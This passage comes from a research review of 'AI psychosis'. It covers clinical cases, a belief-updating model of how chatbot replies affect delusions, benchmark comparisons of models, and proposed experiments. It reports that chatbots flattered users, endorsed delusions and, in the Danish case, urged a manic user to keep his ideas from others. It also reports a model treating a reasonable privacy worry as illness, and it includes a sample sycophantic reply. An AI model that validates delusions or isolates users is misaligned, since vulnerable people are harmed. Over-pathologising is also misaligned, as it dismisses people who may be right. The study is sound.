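Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what they are starting to experience.

This fits the accounts in which a delusion is easiest to change while it is forming. A person in delusional mood has no firm explanation yet, so their prior has low precision and a chatbot's suggestion can change the belief a lot. A chatbot can do less to strengthen a delusion that someone has already held for ten years.

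Age could also explain the result. First episodes usually happen to young people, who also use chatbots more. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data from the research organisation RAND in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice, and it describes these as the peak years for the onset of psychosis. First-episode patients would therefore be over-represented among the cases even if chatbots were equally risky at every stage of illness.

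First-episode patients were significantly less common among the 17 patients who used AI without apparent harm than among the patients with AI psychosis. If the only reason for the difference were that young people are more likely to use chatbots, first-episode patients should have been about equally common in both groups. This counts against the simplest version of the age explanation, but the group of 17 is small, and its members may have used chatbots much less intensively than the patients with AI psychosis.

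The raters' judgement may also have played a part. A clinician has less reason to blame a chatbot for a new delusion when the patient has been psychotic for years, because the existing illness is an obvious explanation. In a first episode, the chatbot may be the most striking recent change in the patient's life. The 61% is also imprecise because it is based on only 28 cases, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

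The raters also classified the chatbot's role, using categories that nobody has clinically validated. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of cases and was the object of the delusion in another 21%. They rarely thought it had set off new symptoms. If they were right, these cases are better evidence of how a delusion grows than of how it starts.

### A first episode of mania

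One Danish case, which Østergaard and the patient's psychiatrist described in August 2026, looks more like a delusion that started with a chatbot. The patient, a man in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He was finishing his master's thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. He had been using ChatGPT for mundane tasks. About three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The reply impressed him so much that he began to use the chatbot intensively.

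Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT validated these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who wouldn't understand. In terms of the update rule, it expanded his beliefs and discouraged him from seeking out other people's doubts. He contacted several politicians, and his family eventually took him to hospital, where doctors found him manic and delusional.

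His recovery is harder to interpret. He never took the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed, but three weeks after leaving hospital he had no delusions, and at seven months he was well and working full-time. We might expect this course in a previously healthy person whose belief depended on a particular social setting. But he had kept talking to ChatGPT on the ward, and it had kept confirming his ideas while his symptoms seemed to fade. That would be surprising if its agreement sustained the symptoms. It is uncertain how much they faded there, because he later said that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged.

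The patient is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they acknowledge they can't know what would have happened otherwise. He uploaded 200 pages of the diary before the delusions began, which supports their view. But the upload could itself have been an early sign of mania in a man already under considerable strain.

The case also shows that records can easily miss a chatbot's involvement. The man mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. Its role became known about six months after he left hospital, when he read a newspaper article about such delusions and contacted the journalist.

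### If the illness comes first

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described Ms. A's case, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Sarma points out in a UCSF article (2026) that the showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. A person who is becoming manic talks more and sleeps less, and a chatbot is available all night. It can also always provide the explanations that a person in delusional mood is looking for.

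Some evidence for this reading predates chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional experiences early on. Search engines don't praise their users, so people evidently look for answers online without that encouragement. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, found that young adults at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to report interactions with AI that involved possible delusions. They surveyed people only once, so the risk could have led to the interactions or the interactions could have raised the risk scores.

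Chat logs have the advantage of preserving the order of messages, which Mehta and colleagues relied on, but one message can predict another without causing it. Suppose a user who already believes that the neighbours are spying on them writes only that the neighbours have been "acting strange again". A coder marks this message as harmless. In response, the chatbot says that the neighbours may be watching, and the user then states the belief openly. In the data, the chatbot's delusional message comes before the user's, even though the user already held the belief.

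A chat log also begins with the first message, while an illness may begin weeks earlier with poor sleep or a vague sense that something is wrong. Hospital records can cover that earlier period, but they depend on what patients remember and what clinicians ask. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher would need to know whether the person's conviction was already growing before heavy chatbot use began. Neither chat logs nor typical clinical notes contain regular measurements of conviction.

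Both readings can be true of the same person. Sarma suggests that some people would have become ill anyway, but became ill sooner or more severely because of the chatbot. This is consistent with the large share of Vanderbilt cases in which the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms. But the notes would look much the same if the illness was getting worse by itself while the patient described it to a chatbot.

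## Which replies can correct a false belief

A chatbot's next reply can weaken or strengthen a delusion, whatever caused it. In the update rule, a reply changes the belief by the learning rate times the prediction error.

A corrective signal is a reply that produces a prediction error against the false belief and has enough weight to change it. A reply that repeats the belief produces no prediction error. An objection does, but if the user doesn't trust its source, the learning rate is close to zero and the belief barely changes.

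The reply must also be hard to explain away. Suppose a woman thinks there are microphones in her flat, and a search finds none. If she expected a search to find them four times in five, an empty result is five times as likely without microphones as with them (100% against 20%), so her odds that they exist fall by a factor of five. If she decides afterwards that professionals hid them, and that a search would find them only one time in ten, those odds fall by a factor of just 1.1.

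Finally, the reply must not drive the user away, because a user who leaves misses every later correction and may find a more agreeable source. These conditions can conflict. Stronger contradiction produces a larger prediction error, but a confident user may conclude from it that the chatbot is unreliable, as the man with the physics idea concluded about his friend.

### What different kinds of reply contribute

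A chatbot that refuses to elaborate on a delusion adds no false evidence, but it also produces no prediction error, so the belief does not change. Some users may take the refusal as approval, as people often do with neutral replies.

Disagreement works better with reasons. If a chatbot writes only "I don't think so", the effect depends entirely on how much the user trusts it, whereas a reason the user can check is somewhat persuasive even without that trust. The evidence should also be unselected, since even true facts can mislead when a chatbot picks them to suit a conclusion. Random examples lowered people's confidence in a wrong rule more than examples chosen to contradict them did.

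A rival explanation gives the user another way to make sense of the same experience. An observation counts against a belief only if a rival explanation predicts it better. People in delusional mood feel that their experiences need an explanation, so if a chatbot rejects theirs without offering another, they may well return to it.

A test can help if the user says beforehand what result would count against the belief, because this makes the result harder to explain away. But a test can also go wrong. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave chatbots messages from a fictional user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. With no earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 rejected the idea but suggested perceptual tests that might disprove it. The user would have judged the results on their own, and someone committed to the theory could easily have made them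 fit.

Stating uncertainty gives a reply less weight, but it also makes the chatbot look less foolish if it gets a detail wrong. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, detailed replies with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. But the uncertainty should match the question. When the fictional user suggested that they and Claude Opus 4.5 were the only conscious minds, Claude at first replied that its own inner life was "genuinely uncertain". Many philosophers would accept that answer, but it did little to correct this user.

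A chatbot can refer the user to other people, whose errors are independent of its own. A friend can also see things that the chatbot can't. The referral doesn't contradict the belief, so it helps only if the user follows it and the other person disagrees with the belief.

### One statement and three replies

Imagine a user who writes: "My neighbour's porch light flickers whenever I think about moving away. Someone is warning me not to go."

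A sycophantic chatbot might reply: "Most people would never have noticed that. The timing suggests that whoever is doing this knows your plans." This reply praises the user, accepts the warning as real and adds a claim about the person behind it.

A blunt reply would be: "Nobody is warning you. This is a delusion and you need a psychiatrist."

A corrective reply could be: "That sounds frightening, and I can see why the timing bothers you, but I don't think it's a warning. Loose bulbs and motion sensors often make lights flicker, and it's easy to forget the flickers that happened while you were thinking about something else. I can't see the light, so I may be wrong about the cause. Could a friend sit with you this evening and note the time of every flicker, while you write down when you think about moving? If it's a warning, the two lists should match."

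The table applies the update rule to each reply. Positive numbers mean that the light is a warning, and negative numbers mean that it is not. The user's belief starts at 4, with a precision of 1. The replies' values and precisions are invented and assume that the user trusts agreement most and the blunt reply least. The last column shows the final belief if a friend then kept the record and it counted against the warning, with a value of −4 and a precision of 1.

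| Reply | Value | Precision | Belief after the reply | Belief after the friend's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | – | – | 4 | 0 |
| Sycophantic | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Blunt | −6 | 0.1 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Corrective | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.4 |

The blunt reply produces the largest prediction error, 10 points, but lowers the belief by less than 1 point. This result depends entirely on the low precision the user gives the reply. At a precision of 0.25, the blunt reply would work as well as the corrective one, and at 0.5 it would work better. The argument against bluntness therefore depends on how people react to it, which can't be determined from the rule.

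The blunt and corrective replies are almost equally effective once the friend has kept the record. But only the corrective reply suggests keeping one, so most of its advantage comes from leading the friend to gather better evidence than the chatbot has.

### How clinicians talk about delusions

Clinicians have long had to choose between agreeing with a delusion and contradicting it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual advice as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real and distressing for the patient, avoids endorsing the belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and further help. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) similarly describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and recommends that chatbots offer alternative explanations.

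Flat contradiction can backfire by making the patient defensive and damaging the relationship with the clinician. Aquilina and colleagues cite a qualitative study of acute care in which psychiatrists asked what patients believed and how it affected them, but were cautious about questioning whether it was true. In terms of the update rule, this caution protected the precision patients would assign to anything the psychiatrists said later. The study describes what psychiatrists do and why, but doesn't measure how much a blunt reply would change a patient's belief.

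Therapists are cautious with a delusion, but they also examine the evidence for it together with the patient. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as central to weakening conviction. It also cites a review which found that psychotherapy before a first psychotic episode can substantially reduce the number of people who go on to have one. A therapist has weeks to go through the evidence and can see when a patient is becoming upset, while a chatbot has only the text and its user can leave at any time.

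### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Open disagreement from a chatbot has worked fairly well at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

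If we treat the chatbot's case as evidence that the theory is certainly false, a 20% fall in belief means a learning rate of 0.2, so participants gave the chatbot about a quarter of the precision they gave their own belief. Advice usually moves people further, on average 39% of the way towards the adviser's view, but these participants held their beliefs firmly. Most still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

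Later experiments suggest that the chatbot worked through reasoned disagreement rather than any special trust in machines. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions and found that its success depended on facts and evidence. In another 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

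The same method can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. People rated the chatbot more favourably when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI also increased more. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote a theory.

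Conspiracy beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for delusions. They usually concern public events, so a chatbot can cite engineering reports or court records, but it has no published source to cite about the user's porch light. People also tend to pick up conspiracy theories from others and share them with a community. A delusion is more often about the believer personally and may rest on experiences that feel like direct evidence. When the light flickers again, it may feel just as meaningful as before.

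The participants also hadn't developed their theories with the chatbot that argued against them. A user whose delusion grew while a chatbot agreed with it for months would have to reconcile the chatbot's correction with its earlier replies.

### How chatbots reply to delusional statements

Early tests used short scripts. For psychosis-bench, described in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues put eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. They rated how far each reply confirmed a delusion, from 0 to 2, and also whether it enabled harm and whether it offered help. The average score for confirming delusions was 0.91, and the models offered help in only about a third of the turns that called for it. Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, reports that Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. The models did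 worse when the danger was less obvious, and all of them did poorly with a user who was planning a cult but called it a commune or retreat.

Elaine Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT's replies to single messages in a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They sent it 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 comparison statements, according to The Washington Times (2026). JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT often replied inappropriately to the psychotic statements, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. The most quoted result is the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. That ratio compares replies to psychotic statements with replies to ordinary ones, so it is large partly because ordinary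 statements rarely get a bad reply.

A single message can't show how a chatbot behaves after months of conversation. To study this, Nicholls and colleagues produced a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played the fictional user, Lee, and GPT-5 gradually joined in the simulation delusion. They then gave five other models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by a test message. Human raters scored 195 of the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

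Across all conditions, the average risk score was 1.91 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.51 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full conversation. The two safer models became safer overall with some history, apparently because the earlier messages made Lee's condition easier to recognise. The study used one invented conversation and usually one reply per test, so the differences between the two groups of models are more reliable than the exact scores.

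Gemini often gave advice that could prevent harm without questioning the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but on the grounds that they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. Under the update rule, this combines sensible advice about medication with an echo of the delusion. It also makes Lee's safety depend on whether he accepts Gemini's account of how the simulation works.

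Claude Opus 4.5 often began its corrections by saying that it needed to pause. It then described the experience as a possible symptom, admitted that it had been wrong to encourage the belief, and urged Lee to contact other people. Such an admission could discredit the chatbot's earlier replies in a way that an outside objection can't. In the physics example, the man's friend could lower his belief by only 0.5 after ten echoing replies. If the chatbot convinced the man that those replies were worthless, the friend could lower it by 3 again. But the man might also stop trusting the chatbot once he learns that it misled him ten times. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common.

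For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (August 2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave newer models each excerpt up to a user's message and had GPT-5.1 judge the reply for 16 behaviours. They tested each behaviour on excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Dismissed evidence against it | Discouraged self-harm |
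|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 1.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.4% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 6.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 5.7% | 30.0% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 22.4% | 28.0% |

The fall from the original chatbots to the newer models is partly due to how the researchers picked the excerpts. They chose some of the worst moments in the logs, and even GPT-4o did much better when they reran it. The differences between the newer models are more informative because they all received the same excerpts.

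A model can endorse fewer delusions without correcting more of them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed delusions less often than Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. The 16 scored behaviours don't include reasoned disagreement with a delusion, so a model could score well by saying very little.

When Moore and colleagues added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to contradict the finding that history made the safer models safer. The first part of a conversation may reveal the delusion, while later parts mostly add pressure to go along with it. The excerpts in *DelusionEval* already revealed the problem, so more history could only add pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a hint of the same pattern. Its safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 with 50 turns of history,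 then fell to 2.47 with all 116.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Some models detect that a user is in trouble but don't respond accordingly. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations in which users became increasingly distressed, some with a delusion and some without. When asked to assess distress, the models detected it about equally well in both cases. But at the most dangerous stage, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users with a delusion to help in only 8.3% of its replies, compared with 37.2% for users without one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem and confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies.

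Emotional support didn't explain the difference. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer offers of help when the user had a delusion (r = −0.44), but with slightly more when the user was only distressed (r = 0.26). This supports the distinction clinicians draw between validating a feeling and validating a belief.

Instructions can help the weaker models. The four open models that Aquilina and colleagues tried to improve confirmed delusions less often when they checked for a delusion before each reply and then decided how to respond. Checking only for distress did not have this effect. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also found that delusional language increased less over simulated conversations when a chatbot considered how delusional the user's messages seemed.

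Sterna and colleagues sent the same 30 messages, one for each day, to 15 models. The fictional user began with ordinary worries about online privacy and gradually became psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated this as a possible mental health problem. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did, but they never advised the user to step back from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure because the chatbot had become part of the delusion. In other cases, it is less clear whether a chatbot should give this advice, since a user who trusts it may also accept its corrections.

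All these results can quickly become outdated. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, run through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface that researchers normally use. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and flattered users more often than it disagreed with them. GPT-4o suggested outside help mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more often as the delusion developed.

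The website and the programming interface gave quite different results, especially for GPT-4o. An earlier test of GPT-5 through the programming interface, in August 2025, found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. Developers have released newer models since these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what users see now.

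All of these tests rate the chatbot's reply, and none measures how the reply affects a real person's delusion. *Lost in Delusion*, *AI Psychosis* and the study by Kirgis and colleagues used simulated users, while the others used fixed messages or old logs. There is too little research on people with delusions to make up for this. Only seven of the 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* focused on AI psychosis.

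### The costs of correcting too much

A chatbot that looks for delusions will sometimes doubt people who are right. Psychiatrists call one version of this mistake the Martha Mitchell effect. Mitchell was married to Richard Nixon's attorney general, and many people dismissed her true claims about Watergate as delusions. Some people do have stalkers, employers who monitor them or relatives who steal from them. A chatbot usually can't check such claims, and treating a true report as a symptom may badly harm someone in danger.

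Because delusions are rare, even a good detector would often flag conversations that don't involve one. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. In every 1,000 conversations, it would flag about one correctly and ten wrongly, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. Real detectors can be much worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B check for delusions, it wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

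Carlbring and Andersson propose that signs of psychosis should switch a chatbot into a safer mode. Because many of these switches would be false alarms, the mode would have to be acceptable to people who are well. Rival explanations and ways to test them are more suitable for these people than a diagnosis, because they are also useful to someone whose suspicion might be correct.

A chatbot can offer a clinical explanation too soon, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on the third day of the script by Sterna and colleagues. The user mentioned a bad night spent worrying about being watched, and asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits. The question was reasonable, because companies do track people to influence what they buy. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the worry as a mental health problem and advised the user to stop talking to it. Sterna and colleagues argue that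 someone at this stage may need reassurance and help testing the idea before a referral. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, the same model was also more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5 (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2).

A commenter on *AI Induced Psychosis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the worry that a chatbot trained to respond like a therapist might learn to hide its disagreement. A researcher with a flawed plan could then get gentle encouragement instead of a list of the flaws. In the corrective reply about the porch light, the chatbot avoids this by saying plainly that it doesn't think the light is a warning.

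Users may also leave for a more agreeable product. Suppose a third of the people who got that corrective reply switched to the sycophantic chatbot. Their belief would rise by 1 while everyone else's fell by 2, so the average fall would be 1 instead of 2. Belief would still fall on average unless at least two-thirds of them left. But the people who leave might well be those with the firmest delusions, and the average would not show the harm to them.

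OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold and rigid, and within days OpenAI restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. Nicholls and colleagues report that later versions of GPT-5 tried to restore some warmth while strengthening the safeguards. Their results suggest that a model can be both warm and safe, since Claude Opus 4.5 was among the two safest models and became warmer as the conversation grew longer. They caution that such warmth might also make a user more dependent on the chatbot. A colder tone did not guarantee safety, since an early version of GPT-5 joined in Lee's delusion for 116 turns.

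## How the predictions could be tested

Rating a chatbot's replies can show whether it agrees with a delusion, but not how that agreement affects the reader. To find that out, researchers need experiments in which the update rule and competing explanations predict different results.

### Five rival explanations

Users may reason soundly from biased evidence. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues and by Batista and Griffiths showed that biased evidence alone can make such a user sure of something false. In theories of psychosis, there is also a fault in how the person reasons, because they give prediction errors the wrong weight. The hypothesis about chatbots combines these two ideas. It holds that a chatbot's agreement makes many users more certain than they should be, and that it does the most harm to those who misjudge how reliable evidence is.

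Users may keep talking to a chatbot because it makes them feel good, an explanation that gives belief updating a smaller role. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot had extra appeal as a source of personal advice. Feeling understood accounted statistically for 59% of that extra appeal and good mood for 34% (the shares overlap), while greater certainty did not explain it.

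Sleep loss or mania could cause both the delusion and the long nights of chatbot use, as may have happened to the man Shah and Morrin describe. The illness may also come before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He started spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. His heavy use can't have caused the illness, though it could have affected his recovery.

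| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mis-weighted prediction errors | Agreement does more harm to people who misjudge reliability on unrelated tasks | Scores on those tasks don't predict who is affected |
| Sound inference from biased evidence | Healthy users are affected too, but less so once they know how often the chatbot agrees | Users who know this become just as certain |
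| Reward and attachment | Praise and warmth prolong use, and certainty depends on how rewarding the chatbot is | Certainty rises equally with a chatbot that users don't enjoy |
| Sleep loss or mania | Conviction follows lost sleep and raised mood, whichever chatbot people use | Conviction rises in rested users with normal mood |
| Illness before heavy use | Conviction is already growing when heavy use begins | Conviction is stable beforehand and depends on which chatbot people are randomly given |

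Several of these explanations could apply to the same patient. A sleepless person may weigh evidence badly and also enjoy the chatbot's company, so an experiment has to vary one factor while holding the others constant.

### What one change of belief can't reveal

Suppose a person's estimate of some quantity is 0, a chatbot says 10, and the estimate moves to 5. The learning rate is 1/2. It equals q / (p + q), where p is the precision of the prior and q is the precision of the reply, so both precisions could be 1 or both could be 10. The learning rate alone is therefore not enough to determine either precision. More elaborate learning models have the same problem, because the effect of a prediction error in those models also depends on a ratio of precisions, as *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (2023) explains.

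More replies of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because in both the person's belief would shift by 1/2 of the first prediction error, 1/3 of the second and 1/4 of the third.

Asking people how confident they are helps distinguish the two cases. After the first reply, the belief has a precision of 2 in one case and 20 in the other. If researchers ask for a range that the person is 95% sure contains the true value, that range should extend about 1.4 either side of 5 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. People may be bad at stating such ranges, so researchers would first have to test them on a quantity whose uncertainty is known, such as the centre of a cloud of scattered dots.

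A sequence of replies can show whether certainty is building up. Steps that shrink from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 suggest that it is. Someone who expects the truth to keep changing might instead move by 1/2 every time.

A chatbot could make a user less responsive to a friend's objection either by making his belief firmer or by weakening his trust in the friend. After ten echoes from the chatbot, a friend's objection moved the man with the physics idea by only 1/12 of the prediction error. It would have moved him just as little if the chatbot had left his belief at a precision of 1 but persuaded him to give his friend a precision of 1/11. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the friend comment on something the chatbot never discussed, where the man's belief has a precision of 1. The comment should move him by 1/2 of the prediction error if the echoes only made his first belief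 firmer, but by 1/12 if he has lost trust in the friend.

Researchers can also change how reliable a source is and tell participants about the change. If a source's typical error triples, its precision falls to a ninth, and a learning rate of 1/2 should drop to 1/10. The first-episode patients in the study by Haarsma and colleagues seemed not to make this kind of adjustment.

### Checking the method on simulated people

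Real answers are noisy, so even a well-designed task may not let researchers estimate precisions or learning rates accurately. They can check this in advance with a parameter recovery test, in which they simulate participants with known values, fit the model to the simulated answers, and compare its estimates with those values.

Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested parameter recovery for a model of a game in which players learn whether to trust an adviser. On a scale where 1 is perfect, recovery ranged from 0.44 to 0.96 across the model's seven parameters. It was worst for the parameter that captures how much an adviser's apparent changeability affects what a player learns about him. The researchers also had 39 healthy people play the game twice, two weeks apart. For six of the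 seven parameters, the agreement between the two sessions was below 0.5.

The baseline learning rate had the best recovery, at 0.96, but it also differed a lot between the two sessions. Noise in the method can't explain much of that difference, so the players had probably changed. Karvelis and colleagues suspect passing states such as mood, motivation and energy. They mention another experiment in which sleep deprivation, but not proneness to psychosis, affected performance on a visual task. If a chatbot study tested people only once, researchers could easily mistake the effects of a bad night's sleep for a lasting vulnerability.

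Some of the noise comes from asking for yes-or-no answers, which contain little information. Karvelis and colleagues recommend answers on a continuous scale. Hess, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry*, kept the choices between two options in a learning game but also modelled how long people took to make them. Response times were related to players' uncertainty about the outcome, and using both kinds of data made the parameters easier to recover. With a chatbot, response times would also depend on how long each reply takes to read, so sliders are probably better.

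### A chatbot whose agreement means nothing

The advice-taking game uses videos of real advisers, which limits what researchers can control. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* notes that they couldn't vary how often an adviser switched strategy independently of his ordinary inconsistency. A scripted chatbot would let them do this, and also let them vary how often the adviser agrees with the participant without changing how often it is right.

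Suppose participants answer yes-or-no questions that are so hard that they are right half the time. They rate their confidence on a slider, see a chatbot's answer and rate it again. The experiment could use four chatbots:

| Chatbot | Agrees overall | Is right | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and uninformative | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
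| Agreeable and informative | 80% | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| Critical and informative | 20% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Critical and uninformative | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The two informative chatbots are equally accurate, but a user who knew these figures would interpret their replies differently. Disagreement from the agreeable chatbot proves that the user is wrong, because it never contradicts a right answer. The critical one never endorses a wrong answer, so its agreement proves that the user is right. The user should give no weight to replies from the other two chatbots.

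Half of the participants would see the correct answers as they went along, and half would get no feedback. Everyone would then see an independent expert contradict some of their answers. If the hypothesis is right, participants without feedback should become more confident when the agreeable, uninformative chatbot agrees with them, and the expert should then have less effect on them. It would count against the hypothesis if the chatbot's agreement left their confidence unchanged, or raised it without making them harder to correct.

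The group with feedback could show whether a fault in weighting contributes to the results beyond the effect of biased evidence. If it does, people prone to psychosis should be slower to stop trusting the uninformative chatbot. If they adjust as quickly as everyone else and are no harder to correct, sound inference from biased evidence would be enough to explain the results.

### Silence, echo, enlargement and praise

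Most sycophantic replies have several effects at once, so a second experiment would test each effect in a separate group. Participants could design a paper bridge and estimate how much weight it would hold. Giving up this belief should not upset anyone, and researchers can check the estimate by loading the bridge until it collapses.

One chatbot would help the participant describe the bridge design without commenting on its strength. A second would repeat the participant's estimate of the bridge's maximum load as its own, a third would give an estimate 20% higher, and a fourth would praise the participant's creativity but say nothing about the load. A control group would talk to a chatbot about something else. All participants would then learn that a similar bridge had collapsed under a much lighter load, and could revise their estimates.

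| Chatbot's behaviour | Estimate before the bad news | Confidence before the bad news | Effect of the bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Full |
| Echo | Unchanged | Higher | Reduced |
| Enlargement | Higher | Higher | Reduced |
| Praise | Unchanged | Unchanged | Full |

The most important comparison is between people who hear their own estimate repeated and people who hear no opinion. If the first group were no more confident and revised their estimates just as readily, that would be strong evidence against the idea of unearned certainty. If praise alone made people as hard to correct as repetition did, reward would seem a better explanation, although some participants might take a compliment about creativity as evidence that the bridge is strong.

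A chatbot's silence about a design may affect some participants in the same way as agreement, so researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they would have expected the chatbot to point out a weak design. Under the update rule, silence should raise confidence only in those who say yes.

All groups should exchange the same number of messages with the chatbots, and participants could then continue if they wished. Praise should make more of them continue. The researchers would also have to check that the chatbots behaved as instructed. Ibrahim and colleagues did this by testing their chatbots before the study, having a language model rate a sample of the conversations, and asking participants how validating or challenging the chatbot had been.

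### Measuring surprise

None of these experiments measures prediction error directly, but a slider could. Haarsma and colleagues were able to calculate each error directly from their participants' predictions, without a model. In a chatbot study, users could use the slider to predict how strongly the next reply will support their idea, then rate how strongly it did. The difference is the prediction error about the reply. This isn't quite the same as the error about the idea, because a user can be surprised by an objection and still think it is wrong. Asking for a prediction every time might make people suspicious, so researchers should ask only occasionally.

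The claim that agreement deprives users of a prediction error would be wrong if ordinary agreement surprised them as much as objections do. If objections surprised users but didn't change their belief, the problem would be how much weight they give the error.

Pupil size can be measured without interrupting the conversation. Pupils widen briefly when something unexpected happens, and Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*, studied this response as people learned associations. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* used it to study proneness to psychosis in 90 people from the general population. Participants watched sequences of up to ten patches on a screen and judged which of two hidden sources was active at the end. The source could switch at any point. The 20% of participants most prone to psychosis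 gave less weight to late evidence. Their pupil responses were also smaller overall and tracked the probability of a switch less reliably.

This fits a brain that doesn't register when old beliefs are no longer reliable, but pupil measurements would be hard to use in a conversation. Each person in that study completed about 1,300 sequences, far more than the number of chatbot replies anyone could read in a laboratory. Pupils also react to brightness and mental effort, and they show the size of a surprise but not its direction, so a lavish compliment might look the same as an objection.

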